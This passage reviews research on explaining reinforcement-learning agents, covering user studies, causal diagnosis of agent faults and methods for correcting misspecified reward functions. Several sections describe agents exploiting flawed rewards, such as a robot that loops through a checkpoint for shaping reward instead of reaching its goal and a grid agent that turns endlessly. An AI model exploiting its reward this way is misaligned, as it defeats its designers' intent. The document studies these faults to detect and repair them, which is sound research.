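*Position* (Dodge and Burnett, 2020) also describes practical problems with prediction tests. In one experiment by Dodge and Burnett's group, participants in four explanation conditions predicted an agent's choice at 14 moments. At some moments almost everyone was right, and at others almost everyone was wrong, with or without an explanation. Questions that easy or that hard can't show which explanation is better. The 14 moments were also a tiny sample of what the agent might do, since it had trained for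 30,000 episodes.

Dodge and Burnett propose that researchers also generate thousands of explanations from the same template and examine them together. Their example is a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend and justified each prediction with similar past cases. In one explanation, the program predicted that a person was likely to reoffend, but only two of the eight similar people had done so. Participants who saw a handful of explanations would rarely come across such a contradiction.

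The same check would also work for the StarCraft template. Over thousands of decisions, researchers could count how often an explanation calls an action "more desirable" even when the reward variables are the same with either action, as in the supply depot example. The count would reveal a fault that could easily go unnoticed in satisfaction ratings.

Ratings are still useful, and Gyevnar and Towers want to keep them alongside objective measures. One reason is that people may dislike an explanation too much to use it, even if it improved decisions in an experiment. Hoffman and colleagues recall that developers of early medical diagnosis programs found doctors unwilling to accept a diagnosis without justification.

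Ratings can also reveal false confidence, which Gyevnar and Towers warn could leave people worse off than no explanation would. Suppose two explanations each help people predict an agent's behaviour correctly six times in ten. People given the first feel certain about all ten predictions, while people given the second feel uncertain about the four they get wrong. Both explanations would score the same on an accuracy test, but only the second group would know when to check the agent's behaviour before relying on it.

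## Experiments in finding an agent's faults

A developer who confidently misdiagnoses an agent's fault will repair the wrong thing. An agent that has not learned enough can look the same from outside as one with causal confusion or a wrong reward function.

### Three faults with one symptom

*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a delivery robot that has only ever encountered blue crates. Suppose a similar robot leaves every red crate behind. Red crates may be heavier, and the robot may never have learned to grip them. It may have learned to look for blue, which accompanied every successful delivery in training but caused none of them. Or the designer may have written a reward function that mistakenly gives reward only for blue crates.

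The developer could tell these faults apart with two checks. The first is to work out whether the reward function, as written, rewards delivering a red crate. The second is to paint a red crate blue, change nothing else, and see whether the robot delivers it.

| Fault | Would delivering a red crate earn reward? | Does the robot deliver the crate once it is blue? |
|---|---|---|
| Not learned enough | Yes | No |
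| Causal confusion | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong reward function | No | Yes |

An explanation has to cover both how the robot makes its choice and how the environment works, including the reward. If it shows only that the robot's choice depends on colour, the developer can't tell causal confusion from a wrong reward function. A causal model of the environment that includes the reward could reveal the designer's mistake but, as with the CartPole hints, not the causal confusion.

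The repairs differ too. Practice with heavy crates would help a robot that can't grip them, and practice with crates of many colours would help one that looks for blue. If the reward function gives reward only for blue crates, further training would make the robot better at ignoring red ones. Real faults can be harder to separate, since an agent may have several at once, and gaps in its training can cause both poor skills and causal confusion.

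### Guessing the goal from an explanation

To recognise a wrong reward function from an agent's behaviour, a developer has to work out what the agent is pursuing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people do this. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward function:

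| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and for each ghost eaten while blue |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

A designer could produce the last goal by accident, absurd as it seems. If the reward function penalizes the agent for every step until it dies, the agent may learn to die quickly.

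The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each participant saw all four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each, which produced 1,600 answers. Each question showed a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant chose one of the four goals. Random guesses would be right 25 per cent of the time. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how easy each kind of explanation made the task and how well it helped them understand the goal.

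| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct (%) | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | Video of the agent acting from a similar moment in its training | 53.0 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Action description | Sentence describing the next action | 28.7 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

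Only the video did better than chance for all four goals. According to the abstract, it was the only explanation to beat chance, but the reward forecast was also clearly above chance overall, mainly because of the agent that tries to lose a life. People identified that goal 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 30 per cent for the other three. They only had to notice that the forecast rewards were negative, which was true of no other agent. This suggests that displaying the expected rewards could help with debugging by exposing a reward with the wrong sign.

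The video worked best for the agent that eats pills and ghosts (69.3 per cent) and worst for the one that eats dots (40.5 per cent). For the agent that tries to die, 45 answers were right, but 28 said its goal was to eat pills and ghosts and 21 said it was to survive. An agent that runs at ghosts to die can look much like one that is trying to eat them.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the neural network disagree about which features matter for a given goal. The action description seemed to work for the agent whose goal was survival, with 46.5 per cent of answers correct. However, people who read the description chose survival in 144 of 400 answers, including about a third of their answers about other agents, so part of this success came from a general preference for that answer.

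Participants were also overconfident. They were confident or very confident in about 54 per cent of their answers, while only 35 per cent of all answers were right. The published counts show how little their confidence was worth with three of the four explanations:

| Explanation | Confident or very confident answers (of 400) | Correct among these (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | 271 | 57 |
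| Reward forecast | 180 | 37 |
| Action description | 220 | 28 |
| Saliency map | 188 | 24 |

Accuracy generally rose with confidence for the video but fell for the action description, where people who felt very confident were right only 21 per cent of the time. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and people's ratings of how easy or helpful an explanation was. People rated the action description almost as highly for understanding as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The reward forecast had the second-highest accuracy and the lowest ratings.

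None of the four explanations used an explicit causal model, so the experiment does not show how a causal explanation would have performed. It also had no group that simply watched the agent play. The most successful explanation was a video of the agent playing, so ordinary footage might have worked just as well.

The task was easier than real debugging in one respect, because participants chose from a list that always contained the right answer. But it may also have been unfairly hard. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes pursued their own goals poorly, and suggest that longer training might help. If an agent trained to survive runs into a ghost, a participant may reasonably conclude that its goal is to die. The study would count that answer as a mistake about the goal, even though the agent had not learned enough to avoid the ghost.

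### Planted faults and the people who looked for them

In other experiments, researchers built a fault into an agent and asked people to find it. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship.

The same paper reports that this agent scored almost as well as a normal one, and that people could not pick it out reliably by watching the two play.

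Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning first watched a video of each agent and said which one was faulty. They then studied 20 counterfactual pictures like those in the Pacman experiment. Half of the people saw pictures from an image generator, and the other half saw real frames from the agent's past games, chosen because the agent's network represented them similarly.

| | Generated pictures | Real frames |
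|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent before the explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Picked the faulty agent afterwards | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the exact fault afterwards | 60% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the exact fault beforehand. The generated pictures revealed it because the faulty agent's ship never moved in them. The real frames often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, and sometimes the ship's position changed too. The drop from 63 to 47 per cent was not statistically significant, but the real frames clearly didn't help people pick out the faulty agent. Both groups answered the same questions and saw the same summary chart, so extra practice can't explain the difference between them.

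This is good evidence that explanations can help people find a fault they can't see in the agent's play. But the pictures did not come from an explicit causal model, and the fault was in the agent's input, not its reward. Participants also knew that the faulty agent was blind to one of four things. The coffee-making experiment by Singh and colleagues also gave people a short list of possible causes.

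People can also rate explanations highly when the explanations don't help them diagnose a fault. *ACTER* (2024) showed non-experts simulated car crashes with explanations of how a different sequence of actions would have changed the outcome. Participants rated these explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable than ones that did not suggest other actions, but they were no better at diagnosing or correcting the failure.

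All these participants received explanations that someone else had chosen. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) let people ask for what they wanted to see. Users describe a situation with drop-down menus, such as a car that starts in one lane and ends in another, and the tool retrieves matching video clips from the agent's recorded drives. It does this by translating each request into a formula of temporal logic, which can express conditions like "stays in lane 1 until it is behind another car".

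The researchers made each faulty driver by joining two agents. The first drove normally until a trigger event, such as being in a certain lane near another car, and then the second took over. One second agent preferred the top lane, and another tried to hit other cars. Thirteen people with some training in AI looked for the triggers. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips that an existing method, HIGHLIGHTS, had selected as important.

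In the first task, participants chose the trigger from four options, and all eight ASQ-IT users found it. In the harder task, participants knew the agent was trying to cause collisions and had to propose the trigger themselves. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first idea after seeing more clips, and four of those six improved their score. Only one HIGHLIGHTS user revised an idea, and her score fell. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users gave up the correct trigger for one that was only partly right.

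The study was small, and Amitai and colleagues report no significance tests. The first author sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have prompted some of the revisions. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a later account of the same work, again describes thirteen participants. The results suggest that people find faults more easily when they can test their own ideas, but a larger experiment would need to confirm this.

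### Changing the situation and running the agent again

Searching recordings can't separate possible causes that always occur together. If a car always brakes near trucks, and trucks always drive in the right-hand lane, no selection of clips can show whether the car is reacting to the truck or the lane. To find out, an investigator has to put a truck in another lane and run the agent again.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a report from the AI company DeepMind, presents a method for such experiments. The investigator records a run in a simulator, rewinds it to any step, changes something and lets the agent continue. The investigator can change the environment, the agent's action or its internal memory, although the six published experiments changed only the environment or the agent's behaviour. The investigator then draws a small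 causal model of the suspected explanation and estimates its probabilities from the runs.

In one experiment, the agent walks down a corridor that splits left and right, and a reward pill lies at one end. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor always predicted which side the pill was on. Agent B trained with all four combinations of floor and side. In mazes like the ones Agent A trained in, both agents nearly always find the pill.

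The researchers then moved the pill at random without changing the floor, and in separate runs changed the floor at random. The table gives the probability that each agent goes left.

| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left in an ordinary maze | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Researchers place the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Researchers lay the floor that went with a left-hand pill | 0.996 | 0.515 |

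Agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill. The calculation is the one from the example of doctors and gravely ill patients, with the floor f in place of the severity of the illness:

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(left | f, pill left) · P(f)

When the pill is on the left, agent A almost always goes left on one type of floor and almost never on the other. If the two floors are equally common, it goes left with a probability of about 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, close to the published 0.536. In ordinary mazes, a left-hand pill always comes with the floor that sends agent A left, so the agent's dependence on the floor stays hidden.

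Agent A has causal confusion, but another experiment shows how an agent that has not learned enough behaves differently under intervention. Two agents had to collect a reward in a square room, but one had trained only with rewards in the southern part. The researchers moved the reward around the room. The well-trained agent succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time everywhere. The other succeeded 99 per cent of the time in the south, 71 per cent in the west, 51 per cent in the east and only 23 per cent in the north. It did worse the further it was from familiar situations, and no single misleading feature accounts for its failures.

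Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report an extreme case in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. They were trying to explain an agent that played the video game Amidar. The agent appeared to dodge enemies cleverly, so they expected explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy". But its reactions to altered situations followed no consistent pattern. They debugged their explanation program at length before they suspected the agent. They then removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player elsewhere, and each time the score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so its moves had no general reason that a causal explanation could describe.

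A third DeepMind experiment concerns the agent's goal. The researchers trained one agent to collect green pills and another to collect red ones. They then imagined that an unknown agent took a red pill in a room with both colours. Starting from equal odds for the two agents, their model gave a probability of 0.996 that this was the one rewarded for red pills. It also gave a probability of 0.992 that the agent would have taken a red pill if the gate to the other room had been open instead.

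This looks much better than the Ms. Pacman participants' guesses, but the model included only two possible agents, both well trained. An agent that had never learned to tell the colours apart might also take a red pill, and the calculation would still identify it as the one trained for red. A developer with a faulty reward function would not usually have a list of possible goals that included the right one.

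In all six experiments, the researchers diagnosed the agents themselves and tested no users. They also trained the agents, although the method treats the investigator as knowing nothing about the training. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the work is labour-intensive and that the main difficulty is thinking of the right hypothesis. The floor visibly changes in the maze, but in a complex environment an investigator might discover that the agent ignores the pill and still not know what it follows instead.

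### Testing for spurious features automatically

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, automate part of this search for causal confusion. They note that a feature can be useful in one state and misleading in another. A medical system should consider arm pain when a patient has injured an arm, but not when the patient is having a heart attack. Their program therefore looks for causal confusion in particular states:

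1. Find the critical states, where the agent expects at least as much future reward as in any state it could reach with one action. These tend to come just before a large reward.
2. Take a critical state and force one feature to a different value. Keep the altered state only if it is unfamiliar to the agent.
3. Run the agent from there for a few steps and record its reward.
4. Do the same with comparison policies, some of which trained without certain features.
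5. Report causal confusion if the agent does badly and a comparison policy does much better.

The program measures unfamiliarity as 1/√n, where n is how often the altered state occurs in the agent's recorded runs, and assigns unseen states a value of 1. Gajcin and Dusparic required a value above 0.9, so the agent could have visited the state at most once. The comparison policies help detect when forcing a feature to a new value has made the task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach. Every policy would then fail, and the program would not attribute the failure to a misleading feature.

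In the first test, a taxi had to deliver a passenger. Gajcin and Dusparic added a description of the passenger that normally matched the destination, then scrambled the real destination during training so that the agent had to rely on the description. The program found 16 critical states and reported causal confusion in four, one for each possible destination. In all four, the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. The program correctly reported none when the taxi was collecting a passenger, because the destination doesn't matter at that point. After the researchers trained a new agent to use the destination and ignore the description once the passenger was on board, the program found no causal confusion in any of the 16 states.

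In the second test, an agent copied the car in front instead of watching the traffic light. The program found two critical states and correctly reported a problem in one of them, where the agent was at a red light and the car ahead drove on. A retrained agent passed the test, but the program found only one critical state, so it tested less of the agent's behaviour than before.

ReCCoVER addresses only one of the three faults. Its comparison policies learn from the same reward function as the agent, so if that function is wrong, they should all pursue the wrong goal and the program may have nothing to report. It could also flag causal confusion when the agent was just poorly trained. In the taxi test, the comparison policies had a larger network and could store 32 times as many past moves, so one of them might outperform the agent because it had learned more. A fairer test would compare policies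 from the same training run, with and without the suspect feature.

The researchers also helped the program considerably. They tried only four of the 32 possible combinations of the taxi's five features, including the correct one. They inspected the critical states by hand and decided themselves where the agent should use different features. As in the DeepMind experiments, they had planted the fault and no users took part. Gajcin and Dusparic describe the work as exploratory and hope to automate the manual steps.

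Verma and Srivastava automate the questions instead. Their program gives an agent sequences of actions in a simulator and varies the starting conditions. From the results, it learns what each action requires and what it changes, in terms the user has supplied. By having a robot try crates of other colours, the program could establish that the robot can deliver them. The method assumes that the program can observe everything relevant and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also describes what the robot can do, not what it would choose to do, so it could not show that the robot ignores red crates because nobody rewards it for delivering them.

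### Giving causal explanations to people with a faulty agent

The most direct way to test the debugging claim would be to plant a known error in a reward function and compare causal explanations with another kind. Four searches of arXiv found no such study, although one may have appeared elsewhere. *RACCER* (2023) asked users about agents with different reward functions, but compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) concerns poorly specified rewards, but tests whether people can correct them after a robot points out the problem.

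The main experiment by Druce and colleagues is the closest match. They planted failures in a StarCraft II agent and gave people explanations from a learned causal model. The model's inputs were features of the game that the agent perceived, described in words a player would use, and its outputs were the agent's actions. It therefore described the agent's policy, whereas the equations of Madumal and colleagues describe the game. An explanation might be that the agent attacked a certain place because of the number of enemies in the top half of the map and the health of its marines.

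The planted failures occurred only in specific situations. For example, if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and there was an odd number of marines, the agent would stop attacking and walk towards the enemy. The agent did badly in about a third of the attacks it faced. Participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game and could choose whether to use the agent. They played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after studying the explanations.

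After the explanations, participants understood the agent better and the team performed better. Their trust was also better calibrated, since they relied on the agent more when it would do well and less when it would do badly. Some even used their own units to lure enemies out of the bottom left so that the agent would not fail.

This is the best evidence here that causal explanations help people recognise an agent's faults and work around them, but it is incomplete. Druce and colleagues say they found no significant improvement without explanations, but they don't report the number of participants and leave the full results to another publication. An experimenter also guided participants through the explanations and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play, which may have helped as much as the causal model. The study didn't compare causal explanations with another kind, and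 the planted failures were not errors in the reward function.

Some participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. The same reaction could hinder people looking for errors in a reward function. If a Ms. Pacman agent loses half a point for every step it survives, it can limit its losses by running into a ghost, but someone who assumes that every player wants to live will look for a different explanation.

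## Trials of correcting the reward function

After a developer finds an error in a reward function, someone still has to decide how to correct it. A few experiments have used explanations to improve a reward function, but none of those explanations came from a causal graph.

### A robot that keeps returning to a checkpoint

An invented example shows how a causal explanation could help correct a reward function. A robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. To guide it during training, its designer adds a reward of 1 each time it enters a checkpoint on the way. The goal is five steps beyond the checkpoint, and the discount factor is 0.95.

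The designer expects the robot to pass through the checkpoint once. But the robot can also step off the checkpoint and back on, which takes two steps and earns another 1. Counting from the first entry, the two plans are worth:

Going on to the goal: 1 + 10 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 8.74

Re-entering for ever: 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 10.26

A robot that maximises its reward will therefore never reach the goal.

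Someone watching the robot would see it shuffle back and forth, which could also be a sign of poor training. A causal chain explaining the step off the checkpoint would run from the robot's position to "checkpoint entries" and then to the reward, without passing through the goal. From this, the designer would learn that the added reward keeps the robot there. The chain would have to follow what the robot does next, as in the method of Yu and colleagues, because a graph of the environment alone also contains a chain from the checkpoint to the goal.

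The arrows don't show how much to change the reward. If the designer lowers the checkpoint reward to 0.8, the loop is worth 8.21 and the route to the goal 8.54, so the robot continues to the goal. But if the goal is ten steps away instead of five, the route is worth only 6.79, and the robot goes back to looping.

Potential-based shaping is a more reliable repair. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the checkpoint reward with

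F = 0.95 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose the potential is 1 at the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else. Entering the checkpoint earns 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, and leaving it earns 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1. The robot leaves one step after it enters, so discounting shrinks that loss to 0.95, and each visit is worth 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. The robot gains nothing by looping, but reaching the goal is still worth 10 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 7.74.

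The same cancellation happens for any choice of potentials. Arriving in a state adds its potential, and leaving subtracts it with the same discount. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, all that remains is minus the potential of the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, so the extra reward can't change which policy is best, though it can speed up learning.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't correct a mistake in the original reward. If the designer forgot to penalise collisions with people, no choice of potentials will make the best policy avoid them. A causal chain that ends in "checkpoint entries" would be useful because it locates the fault in the added term, which potential-based shaping can repair.

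### Splitting the value by reward term

Reward decomposition supplies the totals that the causal chain leaves out. It applies when the reward is a sum of terms, r = r₁ + r₂ + …, such as one for checkpoints and one for the goal. The agent then learns a separate value estimate for each term:

Qᵢ(s, a) = expected discounted sum of future rᵢ, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy

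It chooses the action with the highest sum of these estimates. Applied to the robot's two plans, the split looks like this:

| Plan | Checkpoint term | Goal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep re-entering the checkpoint | 10.26 | 0 | 10.26 |
| Go on to the goal | 1 | 7.74 | 8.74 |

The designer can see immediately that the robot gives up 7.74 from the goal for an extra 9.26 from the checkpoint.

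A real display would be harder to read, because each estimate is for a single action and assumes that the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. If the looping robot took one step towards the goal, it would then turn round and re-enter the checkpoint, so the goal term would be zero for that step too. The designer would learn that the robot never reaches the goal from there, but not how much the route to the goal would be worth.

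Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, raise a different objection. The estimates are only numbers, so they don't show which parts of the situation each one depends on. Their extension starts from a structural causal model that divides the state into causal factors, which influence the action and the reward, and background that influences neither. For each reward term, a neural network learns a mask, which keeps some parts of the game's screen and hides the rest. Training pushes the masks towards three properties:

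- sufficiency: the visible parts contain enough information to predict the reward;
- sparsity: each mask shows as little as possible;
- orthogonality: masks for different terms share as little information as possible.

The researchers also alter background features, such as the displayed score, and train the network to extract the same causal factors as before.

The tests used two Atari games. In Gopher, a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. With ordinary reward decomposition, a heat map for the hole-filling estimate highlighted the scoreboard, which changes because of the reward but doesn't cause it. The learned masks highlighted the farmer and the gopher instead. One version of the method, R-Mask, can split the reward into its components when given only the total.

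Lu and colleagues measured fidelity as how often the agent chose the same action from the masked screen as from the full one. For R-Mask, the figure was 84.6 per cent in Gopher and 65.8 per cent in Ms. Pacman. When the masks were not pushed to be sparse and orthogonal, it was 79.9 and 88.2 per cent. R-Mask's masks therefore hid something in Ms. Pacman that mattered to about a third of the agent's decisions. The rewards in Ms. Pacman are hard to separate, because eating an energy pill earns 1 and also lets the agent eat ghosts for 5 each. The researchers acknowledge that such dependence between rewards is a problem for their method.

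R-Mask learns its masks by predicting rewards, so it mainly explains where the reward comes from. A second version, Q-Mask, makes the agent choose its actions from the masked screen, which ties the explanation much more closely to the policy. In the Atari games, however, Q-Mask produced less distinct masks than R-Mask, and its agents scored lower (19.8 against 27.9 in Ms. Pacman). In a small treasure-hunting task with known causes, Q-Mask's masks were more accurate than R-Mask's.

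For the checkpoint robot, a mask could show that the larger estimate depends on the checkpoint, not the goal. But the evaluation consists of computer measures and case studies, so it doesn't show that a designer would spot a faulty term sooner. The closest result from a study with people concerns the reward forecast of Towers and colleagues, which split the expected reward by time step instead of by term.

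### Explaining a reward function that nobody wrote

Many reward functions have no written terms to inspect, because a neural network learned them from people's demonstrations or choices. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explain such a function by comparing two short sequences of actions that start in the same situation. The user sees the average reward per step that the function gives to each. In their illustration, a car that drives straight receives 4 and a car that swerves receives 2. A user might conclude that the function penalises swerving, or perhaps getting close to the next lane.

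A simulator runs both action sequences from the same state, so the different actions caused the different rewards. But no causal graph shows which consequence of swerving lowered the reward, so the user has to work that out.

The program searches for informative pairs and scores each on six qualities: a large difference in reward, similar sequences, variety compared with earlier pairs, a starting point where the choice of action matters, a plausible alternative and brevity. The best search method took about 15 seconds per pair.

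To measure how useful the pairs were, Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network to stand in for a person. The reward function came from demonstrations in a grid world where the player rescues people from a burning building. The network received 46 hand-made features of each sequence, such as the time spent using an object or the average distance from one. After training on 800 pairs, it predicted the rewards of new sequences. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so they explained at most about 36 per cent of the variation. The network predicted rewards better after training on pairs from the best search method than after training on randomly generated pairs.

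Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak substitute for a test with people. Nobody would study 800 pairs, and a person would have to work out the relevant features without help. The test also measures how well the stand-in can imitate the reward function, whereas a designer has to notice where the function differs from what they wanted.

Average rewards could also mislead the designer of the checkpoint robot. In the five steps after entering the checkpoint, the looping robot re-enters it twice and averages 0.4 per step, while a robot that goes on to the goal averages 2. The designer could conclude that the reward function favours going to the goal. These averages don't show the fault because looping earns more reward only when the steps after the fifth are counted.

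### Users who explain what the agent did wrong

Explanations can also go from the user to the program. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, present a method of this kind called ITERS. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Train the agent for 10,000 or 20,000 steps on the current reward.
2. Show the user the ten runs that earned the most.
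3. Let the user mark a stretch of bad behaviour and say what was wrong with it, by naming a feature, an action or a rule.
4. Create 10,000 variants of that stretch, keeping what the user named and randomising the rest.
5. Train a neural network on the variants to predict how often the user has marked such behaviour, and penalise the agent accordingly.

Showing the highest-reward runs makes sense because an agent that exploits its reward function will do so there. The explanation in step 3 determines how the program generalises. If the user names four turns in a row as the problem, the program learns to penalise them anywhere on the map.

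The researchers tested ITERS on three tasks, each with something missing from its reward function. A program played the part of the user.

| Task | Missing from the reward | What the simulated user marked | Average number of marked stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal on a grid | Cost of turning | Four turns in a row | 3 |
| Drive on a highway | Cost of changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 123.33 |
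| Manage a shop's stock | Cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 4.34 |

The grid agent had much the same fault as the checkpoint robot. Each step forward carried a penalty of 1, the reward for reaching the goal was only 1, and turning had no penalty, so the agent turned on the spot and never moved forward.

With a suitable penalty, ITERS corrected the behaviour in all three tasks. Compared with agents trained on the true reward, the grid and stock agents performed about as well, and the highway agent changed lanes about as rarely. Potential-based shaping could not have done this, because turning on the spot would have remained the grid agent's best policy. ITERS has to change which policy is best, so it lacks potential-based shaping's guarantee that the extra reward does no harm.

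The success of the correction depended heavily on the penalty's weight. On the highway, a weight of 2 worked, but weights of 0.5 and 1 did not reduce lane changes enough within 50 cycles. On the grid, a weight of 0.2 corrected the agent more slowly than 0.1, possibly because a strong penalty also discourages good actions. Gajcin and colleagues tried the weights by hand and compared the results with agents trained on the true reward, a comparison that a designer with a faulty reward function could not make.

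Real users would also be less consistent than the simulated one, which always marked exactly the behaviour that the missing term should have penalised. On the highway, a person would have to mark more than a hundred stretches of behaviour. The experiment didn't test ITERS without explanations, so it doesn't show how much marking the explanations spared the user.

### Robots that name what they are unsure about

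In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot gives the explanation and the person responds with a demonstration. The robot is learning to carry a mug of coffee across a table. It should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person. Its reward is a weighted sum of these four features, and it learns the weights from demonstrations.

People find it hard to attend to all four at once. If they pass the laptop at a different distance every time, the robot can't determine whether they don't care about the laptop or were busy keeping the mug upright. The program therefore looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than would be expected if people had paid attention to them. It names such a feature in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and prompts people for more demonstrations.

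The program then weights the two sets of demonstrations so that it relies on the new ones for the feature it named and on the old ones for everything else.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. Each received three kinds of request and, for each kind, gave three demonstrations in each of two tasks. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and learned the reward again. They then used the true reward to score the paths that the new reward ranked highest, on a scale where the best and worst test paths differ by 1.

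| Request | Average change in true reward |
|---|---|
| The robot names the feature it is unsure about | +0.021 |
| The robot first shows the path it would currently take | −0.016 |
| The robot gives no guidance | −0.018 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), though the improvement was only about 2 per cent of the scale. The new demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse with the other two requests.

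Much of the difference comes from the weighting, which the researchers used only when the robot had named a feature. Without the weighting, the demonstrations given after the robot named a feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). They argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. This is fair, but it means that the explanation helped mainly because the program could use it to interpret the demonstrations. The evidence that it improved the demonstrations themselves is weak.

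The explanation changed what people attended to. Most participants said they had emphasised the feature that the robot named, whereas those who had only watched its path often picked the wrong one. But the explanation did not significantly reduce their workload. Five people liked the explanation best, five preferred to see the path, and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred the path found it easier to correct a specific movement than to start from scratch.

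Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by the same team, ask less of the user. People watch two simulated paths and choose the one they prefer. The program starts with beliefs about the reward weights from earlier demonstrations and picks the question whose answer should tell it the most. The study tested two additions:

- an informed prior, which discards what the demonstrations suggested about neglected features, so that the questions concentrate on them;
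- an explanation, which names the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on it.

Another twelve people tried all four combinations of the informed prior and the explanation, including neither and both. They answered ten questions in each of two tasks. The informed prior alone (p = 0.003) and the explanation alone (p = 0.001) each led to a significantly better reward than using neither. The two did about equally well, and using both led to the best reward.

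The published effect sizes are 1.36 for the prior, 1.55 for the explanation and 5.84 for both. Each is the average gain divided by how much the gain varied between people. These values are very large, but they measure consistency more than size, because even a tiny gain produces a high value if nearly everyone gains about the same amount. All participants also began with the same simulated demonstrations, which removed one source of variation.

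Unlike in the first study, explanations made the task significantly easier. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the average fell from 24.7 to 17.6 with the ordinary prior and from 25.1 to 17.2 with the informed prior. Participants also understood the purpose of the questions better, but they did not rank the versions with explanations significantly higher. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

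Simulations by Merker and colleagues suggest that this was a real problem. When simulated users with the ordinary prior received an explanation that always named the right feature, the learned reward levelled off below the one learned without explanations. These users ignored every other feature, so their answers gave no information about how to balance the named feature against the rest. A robot could learn to keep well away from the laptop but become less careful about spilling the coffee. The human participants did benefit from explanations with the ordinary prior, perhaps because they answered only ten questions or kept the other objectives in mind. The paper's main reported gain, of up to 30.8 per cent, also came from the simulations, using the informed prior without any explanation.

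In both experiments with people, the explanations always named the right feature. In practice the program has to infer that feature, and a wrong inference would direct people's attention to a feature they had already taught well. Both experiments also scored the learned reward by using it to choose among existing paths. An agent trained to maximise that reward might find new paths that exploit its remaining errors.

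Neither study is direct evidence for causal explanations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes its question as a causal intervention, but the question intervenes on the person's attention. The explanations name a feature and do not come from a causal graph of the robot or its surroundings. They tell people what the robot still has to learn rather than why it took a particular path.

### Rewards based on mistaken beliefs

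The participants in the robot studies knew what each objective meant and could see the table. Designers may know equally well what they want and still write a bad reward function because they misunderstand the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) formalize this problem in *Expectation Alignment*.

They treat a reward function as the designer's attempt to bring about certain expectations. Each expectation is a triple:

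(Sₑ, relation, k)

Sₑ is a set of states, and the other two parts limit how often the agent should visit them. For example, "never enter the unsafe room" becomes ({unsafe room}, =, 0), and "reach the safe room" becomes ({safe room}, >, 0). The designer chooses a reward function that would meet these expectations in the environment as they imagine it. The reward is misspecified if a policy that is optimal in the real environment violates at least one expectation.

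In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has mixed them up. Suppose the designer believes the left switch is safe and so gives a higher reward for pressing it. The robot presses it and ends up in the unsafe state.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that sometimes no reward function is both acceptable to the designer and effective in practice. The designer will accept only a reward function that favours the left switch, but the robot needs one that favours the right to reach safety. A program can't solve this problem by inferring the reward function the designer actually had in mind, because that function contains the same mistake.

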